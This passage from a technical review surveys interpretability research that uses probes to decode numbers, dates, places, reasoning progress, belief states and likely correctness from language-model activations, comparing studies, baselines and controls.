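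This precision depended on the training examples. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. Even a probe trained on scientific papers had an R² of only 0.51 on numbers in such papers. Its median error was 19%, which suggests that many readings were fairly close but others were far off.

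Yuchi and colleagues suspect that numbers with different roles in a text, such as dates and measurements, vary along different directions. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found some support for this in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, although they studied only the numbers 1 to 9, which they placed in sentences about quantity, order, arithmetic and other topics. In a Qwen model trained on mathematics, the main directions of variation for one kind of sentence usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. The numbers were arranged similarly in most kinds of sentence, and a linear map could largely convert one arrangement into another, but a probe fitted to one kind of sentence could still fail on another kind.

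In tests by Yuchi and colleagues, seven models given one worked example chose the larger of two numbers 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A logistic probe on the activations at the prompt's last token was right 94% to 99% of the time.

The probe had an advantage because it was trained on this task, while the models had a single example. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, apparently copying the pattern of the example. Fine-tuning on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and adding the probe's error to the training objective raised it to 95%. A linear probe can also do some of the comparing itself, because if the last activation contains both logarithms, log a − log b is another weighted sum. So the gap shows that the information needed to compare the numbers was available, but not that the models had computed the answer and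 failed to output it.

The experiment also shows that, for a question with only two possible answers, training a probe on the answer can work better than training it on the amounts. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing their separate magnitude readings was no better than guessing. A regression probe trained directly on log₂(a/b) did better on these close pairs, and in four of the seven models, a logistic probe trained on "the first is larger" was much more accurate still. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that these models carry out the comparison the prompt asks for, which would give the logistic probe something more precise to read than the two magnitudes.

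### Digits and waves

Models often add numbers exactly, so they must represent more than an approximate logarithm of each number. Levy and Geva's digit probes, which read most numbers correctly, are evidence for a more exact code. Similar probes for other bases usually got no more than 20% of numbers right, so the result is specific to base 10. Tokenization alone doesn't explain it, because Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999.

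Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, looked for waves. They studied input embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before any layer processes them. Their probe describes every integer n from 0 to 999 by a list s(n) of sine and cosine values with different periods. It then picks the integer with the highest score:

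score(n) = s(n)·(A·h)

Here h is the embedding and A is a matrix of learned weights. A slow wave gives the rough position of a number and a fast wave determines the last digit, as the hour and minute hands of a clock give the time. The probe is formally a classifier with 1,000 classes, but the waves encode how the classes relate to each other, so it can identify numbers missing from its training data.

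In most of the models, the probe was nearly always exactly right on such held-out numbers. Rounding the output of a linear or logarithmic probe to the nearest integer was consistently less accurate. When Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings or replaced them with random vectors, accuracy dropped to zero. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, on which the probe did poorly even though the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. This model probably represents numbers in some other form.

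In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the method to activations at every layer, using text about time, arithmetic, medicine and cooking. The wave probes were over 90% accurate in most cases, and most failures were in the first and last layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial mathematics prompts, but probes trained on the artificial prompts did not work well on ordinary text. These results suggest that the weak fit on scientific papers is partly due to the linear probe, though the two studies used different texts and models.

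When a number spanned several tokens, the activation at its last token revealed the preceding token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, those of a billion or more.

A model's number embeddings can contain a periodic pattern without a linear probe being able to read the last digit from them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including static word embeddings and plain counts of how often each number appears in text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10, but a linear probe could not read a number's last digit from its embeddings at better than chance, because other differences among the numbers obscured the signal. The probe worked well on the transformer, and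 almost perfectly on existing language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. However, the last digit gives no information about a number's size, since numbers as different as 3 and 993 share it.

The logarithmic and periodic findings can both be right. Representational similarity analysis mostly picks up whatever contributes most to distance, while a trained probe can find a much smaller component. Kadlčík and colleagues cite earlier work that found numbers arranged in a helix, which advances along a line as it circles.

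### Which mistakes each code predicts

The way a model encodes numbers internally affects which pairs of numbers are hard for it to compare. It also affects which wrong answers are likely when noise disturbs the encoding of a correct answer, such as 833.

| Code | Likely mistakes for 833 | Hardest comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced value | 831 or 834 | Pairs with a small difference |
| Logarithm | Errors in proportion to size, such as 791 to 875 for noise of 5% | Pairs with a ratio near 1 |
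| Separate digits | 633 or 823 | No dependence on the size of the gap |
| Waves | Errors of a whole period, such as 823 or 843 | Depends on which wave is noisy |

Levy and Geva gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B. Most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit. These errors fit both a digit code and waves with periods of 10 and 100. But a mistake in carrying would have the same effect, so wrong sums are ambiguous evidence about how a model represents the numbers it reads.

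In their comparison task, which avoids this problem, the model had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. With either kind of magnitude code, the model would be expected to make the fewest mistakes on the hundreds, where the gap is widest, but it made the most.

Errors that depend on the ratio between two quantities appear when the task is approximate. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* tested comparisons such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller to 89% when it was three times as large. Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference. The pattern of errors therefore varies with the task and the model, as expected if several codes exist side by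 side.

Kadlčík and colleagues checked how often models' wrong answers to addition and subtraction problems involved numbers that their probe had misread. The share ranged from 0% to 41% across six models, so most arithmetic errors probably have another source.

For a monitor, the kind of mistake matters as well as the average error. A reading that is 5% too high will rarely change a decision, but a wrong leading digit can turn 100 into 900.

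### When the value is in the text

In all these experiments on written numbers, the prompt contains the digits. A probe might therefore assemble the value itself. If an activation merely records which digit stands in each place, a three-digit number is

100·d₁ + 10·d₂ + d₃

A number's value is a weighted sum of its digits, so a linear probe could read the value perfectly from a model with no representation of size. A similar shortcut works for logarithms. In the dataset of Zhu and colleagues, a probe that predicted the logarithm by adding one amount for a number's length and another for its first digit would reach an R² of about 0.9998. Their random-number control matched only the length, and a stricter control would also match the first digit.

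Similar spelling can also be mistaken for similar size, because numbers that look alike are often close in value. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that language models' ratings of how similar two numbers are reflect both shared characters and logarithmic distance. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested models that turn whole texts into vectors for search, and found that similarity between the vectors followed character overlap more closely than numerical distance.

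This design can show how precisely activations preserve a printed number, and in what form. Because the true value is known exactly, the design is also a good way to find a probe's weaknesses, such as poor transfer to a new notation. Zhu et al. and Levy and Geva also changed this encoding while the model was running, to test whether the model uses it. Decoding numbers that a model is about to produce is a separate problem, and *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes performed poorly on it.

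A larger written number can describe a smaller amount, as 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* found that activations for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less similar than activations for different amounts in the same unit.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models which of two quantities with units was larger. For metric lengths in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the true ratio of the lengths explained 69% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. Among pairs within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true ratio explained only 2% and the crude cues 76%. Some of that drop is unavoidable,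 because the ratio hardly varies among such pairs. Still, a probe that accurately reads the number in a length, such as "110", from this model may reveal little about how the model judges the length itself.

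## Decoding dates, places and progress

A name such as "Cleopatra" contains no digits, so a probe cannot read a death year from the text as it might read a printed number. The information has to come from the model's training. But the model could have learned a timeline or which words tend to appear around which names, and a probe might get good dates from either.

### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

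In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a map of the world from a language model. Besides the historical figures, they collected places around the world, in the United States and in New York City; songs, films and books released since 1950; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They fitted ridge probes at every layer to predict latitude and longitude for places and a date for everything else. The table gives R² on names the probes had not seen.

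| Dataset | Names | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear probes, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that the models encode space and time linearly. They concluded that the models learn more than surface statistics and have "basic ingredients of a world model", but did not claim to have found a full model of cause and effect.

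They also found single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They set one of these neurons to different values while the 7B model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". The predicted decade changed for all three works they show (a song, a film and a book). This is some evidence that the model uses the information, but it comes from very few prompts.

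### What word associations can predict

Barenholtz reran the analysis for world places and historical figures with the same probes and the same split between training and test names, but replaced Llama-2's activations with static word embeddings. Each name's vector was the average of its words' vectors. Across three sets of embeddings, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. In the same study, Llama-2 7B's activations gave 0.88 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, close to the original results.

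Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resembled those of eastern or western place names, to see how an average of word vectors could contain a longitude. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to the names of American universities. A probe can add up many of these weak clues, even though none of the words gives a coordinate.

Karkada and colleagues show that such clues are spread widely through a language. They counted how often words appear together in Wikipedia, then deleted the counts for every pair of months. Vectors built from the remaining counts still placed the months in a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, appears more often with "December" than with "August". Word associations can therefore carry graded information as well as group membership.

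Averaged word vectors have a handicap, since they cannot tell apart two people with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also tested entity vectors, which give each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, learned from the article's links and the words around them. Only 89% of the places and 63% of the figures have one, and these names are easier for every method. On this subset the results were:

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
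|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors matched Llama-2 on year of death to within the margin of error. On coordinates they matched only the smaller Pythia model, with the same R² but twice the median error. The comparison favours the entity vectors because they were learned from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets, and each is already linked to the right person or place, whereas Llama-2 is given only the name. Most of Llama-2's advantage over word vectors comes from its layers, since an average of its input embeddings gave an R² of only 0.52 to 0.60.

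### Sorting into groups

A probe can get a high R² by placing each name in the right country or century and ignoring differences within it. To test for this, Barenholtz subtracted the country or century mean from both the readings and the true values, then correlated what was left. A probe that recovers only the country or century would score zero. Within centuries, the correlation was 0.12 for Llama-2, 0.10 for Pythia and 0.05 for GloVe, so none ordered people meaningfully. Within countries, Llama-2 reached 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, while GloVe stayed at about 0.05.

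The high R² and the poor ordering are compatible because 99.6% of the variance in year of death is between centuries, and 96% to 97% of the variance in place is between countries. Guessing the average year of death for each person's century would give an R² of 0.996. Using only three broad eras (before 500, 500 to 1400, and after 1400) would still give 0.80, slightly more than Llama-2's 0.78 on the full set. A probe that only sorts people into three categories could therefore reach an R² of this size.

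Barenholtz concludes that Llama-2's advantage over word vectors lies mostly in this coarse sorting. The evidence for that is better for places than for dates. Suppose a least-squares probe reads a real timeline or map, with errors equally large everywhere and unrelated to position within a group. If a share w of the variance lies within groups, the expected correlation within groups is

r = √( R²w / (R²w + 1 − R²) )

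Applying this formula to Barenholtz's R² values gives the following comparison.

| Reading | Expected within groups | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Year of death, Llama-2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Year of death, Pythia | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Year of death, GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Latitude, Llama-2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Longitude, Llama-2 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Latitude, GloVe | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Longitude, GloVe | 0.18 | 0.05 |

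For year of death, the correlations are what a blurred timeline would produce. Half of Llama-2's readings on the full set miss by more than 95 years, so they could hardly order people within a century, and many must fall in the wrong century. The test therefore cannot distinguish a blurred timeline from sorting. For places, the correlations are well below what an equally blurred map would produce, which suggests that the probes rely on countries.

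Llama-2's activations nevertheless contain more detail about places than this probe recovers. Barenholtz removed the part of the activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had to keep errors small over the whole world, so it mostly used the large differences between countries. Someone who needs fine distinctions within a group may do better with a probe trained on them.

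### Holding out whole regions and periods

If a probe reads a map or a timeline, it should also work on regions and periods missing from its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country or one century at a time. They measured the error for each name as the share of other names whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Guessing gives 0.5, and lower is better. For the 70B model, leaving out a century barely raised this error, from 0.115 to 0.119, but leaving out a country raised it from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction relative to other places, but at the wrong coordinates.

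The result for centuries is evidence against one simple form of sorting, in which the activations hold a separate, unrelated feature for each century. A probe trained on such features would have no weight for a century missing from its training data. But word associations could still explain the result, since people who died in 1690 and 1710 are associated with many of the same words.

Barenholtz left out larger blocks, and every method did much worse. With each of five continents left out in turn, R² was below zero for every method, including Llama-2 (−0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude). Without the Americas in its training data, the Llama-2 probe missed their longitudes by a median of 152 degrees. With each of five periods left out, only the language models did better than a constant guess, with an R² of 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2, compared with −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27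 for the entity vectors.

The models may still have a map despite these failures. A probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes outside its training data, and a linear probe fails at this when the activations encode the quantity along a curve. Probes also have to extrapolate when tested on the earliest and latest periods.

Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding, even on new names, cannot by itself distinguish a model of the world from word associations. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models, and tested none larger than 7 billion parameters. The paper recommends running a static-embedding baseline on the same items as any probe, then checking whether the language model's advantage is just finer sorting. Better evidence would come from cases where the described date or place conflicts with the surrounding words. Static embeddings also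 reproduced part of the published evidence for pain and emotion directions.

If a severity probe's readings are precise enough, the within-group test could also show whether the probe merely detects topics. The test would correlate the readings with severity grades within each topic.

### Years near the present

Models may also space years unevenly. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They compared the ratings with three kinds of distance: the difference between the years' logarithms, the number of digits that have to change to turn one year into the other, and a logarithmic distance measured from 2025. By the last measure, 2015 and 2005 are as far apart as 1925 and 1825, because in both pairs one year is twice as far from 2025 as the other.

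Distance from 2025 fitted best in six models, including GPT-4o, but its R² was never above 0.63. Another distance fitted better in four models, and no distance fitted in the two smallest Llama models. Li and colleagues chose 2025 in advance instead of estimating it. When they looked for the years that each model separated most sharply, they found a fairly clear answer for five models, ranging from 2010 to 2024. Distance from 2025 also fitted best in two of three text-embedding models, so the pattern may come largely from how people write about years.

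If a model represents distant years as closer together than recent ones, a probe's errors should grow with distance from the present, and a single average error would hide this.

A model may also have more than one reference date. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether the next word was more likely to be "was" or "is". In 13 models without chat training, the year at which the tense changed was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. For Llama 3.1 8B that year was 2022, three years before the one Li and colleagues assumed.

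Models use a different process to state the year when asked than to choose a tense. Writing a new date into the system prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of tests but the tense in only 1.7%. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction that controls the tense. When they replaced an activation's component along that direction with the component from another year, the tense changed to match. But they scored only whether the tense was past or present/future, so the direction might represent that distinction and not the year.

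### Progress through an answer

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and a user may want to know how much longer the answer will take. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025, revised 2026) trained probes to estimate this. They generated solutions to about 25,000 mathematics problems with each of three small models. They labeled token k of an m-token solution with the fraction k/m, grouped into one of ten equal bins. A linear probe learned to predict the bin from the activation at that token.

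This probe sorts a graded quantity into bins, and its training loss does not depend on their order. To get a graded reading, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues multiplied each bin's midpoint by its predicted probability and added the results. They calculated the errors below from the most likely bin instead. The training data contained no solutions longer than 16,000 tokens.

| Probe at a middle layer | Right bin | Mean error | Mean error on longer solutions |
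|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 1.43 bins | 1.60 bins |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 31% | 1.57 bins | 2.95 bins |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 1.09 bins | 2.02 bins |
| Always guessing a middle bin | 10% | 2.5 bins | 2.5 bins |

Each bin is ten percentage points wide, so a typical error on ordinary solutions is 11 to 16 points. On longer solutions, the DeepScaleR probe did worse than always guessing the same value.

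Token position alone also predicts progress. If solutions average 8,000 tokens, token 4,000 is probably about halfway. On a separate set of mathematics problems, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues compared their probes with an estimate that divides the current position by the dataset's average length. For solutions of up to 16,000 tokens, the best DeepScaleR probe had a mean error of 15.7 points, compared with 18.5 for the position-based estimate. For Qwen3-0.6B, the errors were 19.2 and 23.7. Most of the probes' accuracy could therefore come from position and typical length. On longer solutions, the probes had a larger advantage for the two Qwen models but none for DeepScaleR, though each model had only 30 to 40 such solutions.

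They also trained the models to print their progress as a percentage while they worked. On logic puzzles, the best of these models had a mean error of 15.7 points, while dividing the position by the task's median length gave an error of 6.1. The length-based estimates have an unfair advantage because they use averages from the test solutions, but they show that a low error may not mean much.

Some error is unavoidable because a model can finish the same partial solution in different ways. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each of 3,000 partial solutions per model. The progress implied by a continuation differed from the average for its partial solution by 2.7 points for Qwen3-4B and about 6 points for the other models. This randomness therefore explains only part of the probes' error.

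Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained a regression probe to predict the number of tokens remaining in a model's answer. As a stricter control for position, they used a second probe to estimate the total length from activations at the end of the prompt, then subtracted one for each token generated. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the regression probe's mean error was 37 tokens, compared with 44 for this countdown and 70 for a constant guess. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the regression probe always beat the constant. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13, roughly tied in two and did worse in five. So activations in the middle of an answer often add information to an estimate made at the start.

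The probe's estimate can also rise during an answer. In Qwen3-4B, it rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, but fell by 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. The activations may reflect the extra work ahead, or the probe may have learned only that "Wait" tends to come before more text. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate these explanations.

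How well their probes worked on other datasets also depended on the training task. Probes trained on ordinary questions and answers beat a constant guess in 29 of 44 such tests, compared with only 2 of 28 for probes trained on counting exercises.

In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) conclude from similar work that models internally track their progress. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found little foresight about the content of the reasoning. The correct token was among its probes' top five predictions more than half the time, but only for the next two tokens. The findings are compatible because the type and difficulty of a problem can indicate roughly how long an answer will be without determining its content.

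Comparing the ten-bin probe with the regression probe doesn't show whether binned or continuous training targets work better for reading progress, because the two studies used different models, and one measured the fraction completed while the other measured the tokens remaining.

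## Decoding a model's chance of being right

Researchers have to use a model's answers to estimate its chance of getting a question right, whereas they can look up a quantity such as the year someone died. When a probe's reading disagrees with the estimate, either could be wrong. Artificial data avoids this problem because researchers can calculate the exact probabilities.

### Exact probabilities in small transformers

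Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated the data for *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* with hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few hidden states and output a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens. One simple example outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats.

An observer who knows these rules but not the current state can assign each state a probability. This list of probabilities is the belief state, η. After each token x, Bayes' rule updates it:

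η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of printing x while moving from one state to another. For the example, the rule gives these beliefs about what comes next:

| Tokens seen | The fixed 0 | The fixed 1 | The random digit | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
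| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After either "1, 0" or "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two sequences lead to quite different beliefs. A good predictor has to keep track of this difference because it matters for later tokens.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token of such sequences. They then used least squares to fit a map from an activation a to the exact belief state b:

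b ≈ Wa + c

This is a regression probe with one output per hidden state, and a correct reading matches the probabilities from Bayes' rule. For Mess3, a process with three hidden states, these probabilities form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The readings reproduced this pattern, even when the probe was fitted to only 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the probabilities among the inputs, the readings collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

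The probe might still be reading only next-token probabilities. To check this, Shai and colleagues used a process with 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the probe's readings closely followed distances between the exact beliefs (R² of 0.95), but not distances between the next-token probabilities (R² of 0.31). The probe needed activations from all layers, because the last layer had lost some of the distinctions between beliefs. A probe that reads only the last layer can therefore miss a probability that the network represented in earlier layers.

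*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the same linear geometry in recurrent networks. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tested a case closer to ordinary language by hiding an eight-state variable in the text. Ridge regression recovered an ideal observer's probabilities from the activations of a model trained on this text. But R² was only about 0.08 lower for a comparison model that had seen the eight states just as often without learning how each state limits the next. Easy cases can account for much of a high R², because after enough tokens in one state, the state is obvious and its probability is close to 1.

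### The same test in large models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues tested six existing models with 2 to 9 billion parameters in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). They prompted each model with 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, without explaining the rules. The models' predictions improved over roughly the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the later activations recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99 across 40 processes.

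Probes trained on shuffled or random beliefs had very low R². A stricter control used sequences in which each letter depended at most on the previous one. Balcells and colleagues found that R² remained "surprisingly high" on these sequences for three of the four processes they examined most closely. The R² of 0.83 to 0.99 therefore overstates how well the models track beliefs. The gap in R² between the real and control sequences is better evidence, and it was larger for the processes where the theory predicted a larger gap. In two of the four families of processes, the activations also predicted beliefs better than the exact next-token probabilities did. In the Mess3 family, beliefs and next-token probabilities determine each other, so no linear probe can show which of the two the activations represent.

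Balcells and colleagues also trained a separate readout for each layer to predict the next letter. In most cases, the best readout was more accurate than the model's own output. The readout had an advantage because it was trained on the true probabilities, but the result shows that activations can contain a more accurate probability than the one a model outputs.

A belief about a hidden state is a probability about the data, but a model's chance of being right also depends on what the model will do. No formula gives the exact value of this chance, so probes for it have to learn from the model's past answers.

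### Predicting success from the question

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict the probability that they could answer a question, called P(IK) for "I know". One method had the model state its confidence as a percentage. The other added a small extra output, called a value head, that turned the activation at the question's last token into a probability. The study chose the value head because early experiments showed no major gain from having the model state a percentage.

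Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran a similar test on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer trivia questions and saved the activation at the end of each question. The probe was the difference-of-means direction w between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong:

score = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two means. The score isn't a probability, and it was evaluated only on how well it ranked questions. About 160 questions were enough to find a robust direction.

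One baseline used classifiers trained on vectors from a separate text-embedding model, which has no access to the answering model's activations. On new trivia questions, this baseline did slightly better than the probe. On questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and simple sums, the probe's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.39 higher than the best baseline's. Neither method worked on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

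Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that activations hold information about a model's own abilities that the text of the question lacks. The probe's advantage on new datasets supports this, but the probe and the baselines differed in fitting method as well as in the vectors they used. The probe used a difference of means, while the baselines used logistic regression or decision trees, which may have fitted peculiarities of the trivia questions that a difference of means ignores. The probe could also be detecting how familiar the names in a question are. That would help it predict correctness on questions about cities and birth years, but not on word problems, where the names hardly matter.

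One suggested explanation for the probe's difficulty with GSM8K is that correctness in facts and in arithmetic may lie along different directions. But the probe did well on sums such as 5 plus 2, so the difficulty may come from the several steps of reasoning that GSM8K problems require.

Other researchers have trained regression probes to predict how difficult a question is. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), the predictions had a Spearman correlation with difficulty ratings based on human performance of 0.88 for problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, and 0.81 for programming problems. The correlation was only 0.58 for GSM8K, where the ratings came from language models' attempts. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also fitted a linear regression to difficulty labels from people, and found that the difficulty direction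 was not clearly visible in a low-dimensional projection of the activations.

### Success, difficulty or topic

A probe trained to predict success could be reading the model's chance of being right, how hard people find the question, or its topic. These are hard to separate because models usually do worse on hard questions and some topics are harder than others.

A probe can score well by recognising only a question's topic. Suppose half the questions are about geography, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half are about chemistry, where it is right 50% of the time. A probe that outputs 0.9 for every geography question and 0.5 for every chemistry question has no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.74. Within either subject, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

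One control is therefore to compute AUROC separately within each dataset. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) do this for several confidence measures in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, and point out that a method can raise its pooled score by recognising which dataset a question comes from. Another control is a model that is given only the question's words. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used TF-IDF for this in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. TF-IDF describes a text by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts.

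They trained probes on about 4,000 AMC problems, using a difficulty score from students' results and each model's empirical accuracy. The table gives Spearman correlations for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which they ran at several levels of reasoning.

| Target and method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
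| Human difficulty, linear probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, linear probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

Much of what the probes predict can be predicted from the words alone, but for success rates the probes add 0.15 to 0.19 across all the models. Their advantage is less consistent on programming problems, where TF-IDF had an AUROC of 0.83 for one distilled DeepSeek model and the linear probe had 0.81.

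To test whether the success probe reads only human difficulty, Lugoloobi and colleagues compared how well the probe and the human difficulty scores predict the model's results. A probe that read only human difficulty could not predict those results better than the scores do. The success probe predicted them better at every reasoning level of GPT-OSS-20B. The correlation between its readings and human difficulty also fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as reasoning increased.

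This is good evidence that the probe reads something specific to the model. That could still be a combination of difficulty and topic, for example if the model is weaker at geometry than students are. A stricter baseline would predict the model's success from the question's words and its human difficulty score together.

More reasoning also made success harder to predict, with the correlation falling from 0.58 to 0.40. Part of this drop may come from how success was measured. Lugoloobi and colleagues drew only five answers per question from GPT-OSS-20B, and as a model improves, it gets all five right on more questions, which then can't be ranked against each other. In a separate test of predicting whether the majority answer was right, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A probe with a hidden layer still reached 0.76, so some of the information may remain in a form that a linear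 probe can't read.

A reading taken before the answer begins also cannot show which attempts at a question will succeed, because it is the same for every attempt. To predict that, a probe has to read activations from the answer itself.

### Combining activations from many tokens

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* trained probes to predict whether a forecast would turn out to be correct. The main model has 8 billion parameters and reasons in writing before it gives a forecast. Probes that used activations only up to the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, so most of the ranking information was present before the model began to reason.

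This information might be as simple as whether the news articles in the prompt contain the answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did, compared with 26% to 33% when they didn't. If we take 90% and 30% as typical values, the model's overall accuracy of 37% implies that about 12% of prompts contained the answer. A probe that perfectly detected whether the answer was in the prompt, but nothing else, would have an AUROC of about 0.63 for predicting whether the model was right, so this probably explains only part of the result.

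An answer can have thousands of tokens, and a probe needs some way to combine their activations x₁ to x_N. The study compared three pooling methods:

mean pooling: (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ

attention pooling: Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ is proportional to exp(q·xᵢ)

covariance pooling: (1/N) Σᵢ (Lᵀxᵢ)(Rᵀxᵢ)ᵀ

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight. Attention pooling learns a vector q and gives more weight to tokens whose activations point along it. Covariance pooling learns two matrices, L and R, that each reduce an activation to 64 numbers. It multiplies every number from one set by every number from the other and averages the products over the tokens. These averages show whether two features tend to appear at the same tokens, which an average of the activations can't show. All three methods then pass a weighted sum of the result through σ to get the probability that the forecast is correct.

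Attention probes ranked forecasts well but were consistently overconfident. Covariance probes ranked them equally well and were much better calibrated, so the study compared one of these with stated confidence. The difference in calibration may depend on the model. For GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model, an attention probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.102, close to the 0.097 of the best-calibrated probe of any kind.

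In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested how much a probe adds to the visible text of an answer. They trained a small transformer as a probe on activations from each step of a mathematics solution. The baseline used 11 features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model checked or reversed its work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both a 4-billion- and an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the baseline. The differences were statistically reliable but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that the probe used information from the activations. Adding the probe's reading to the text features still improved the predictions.

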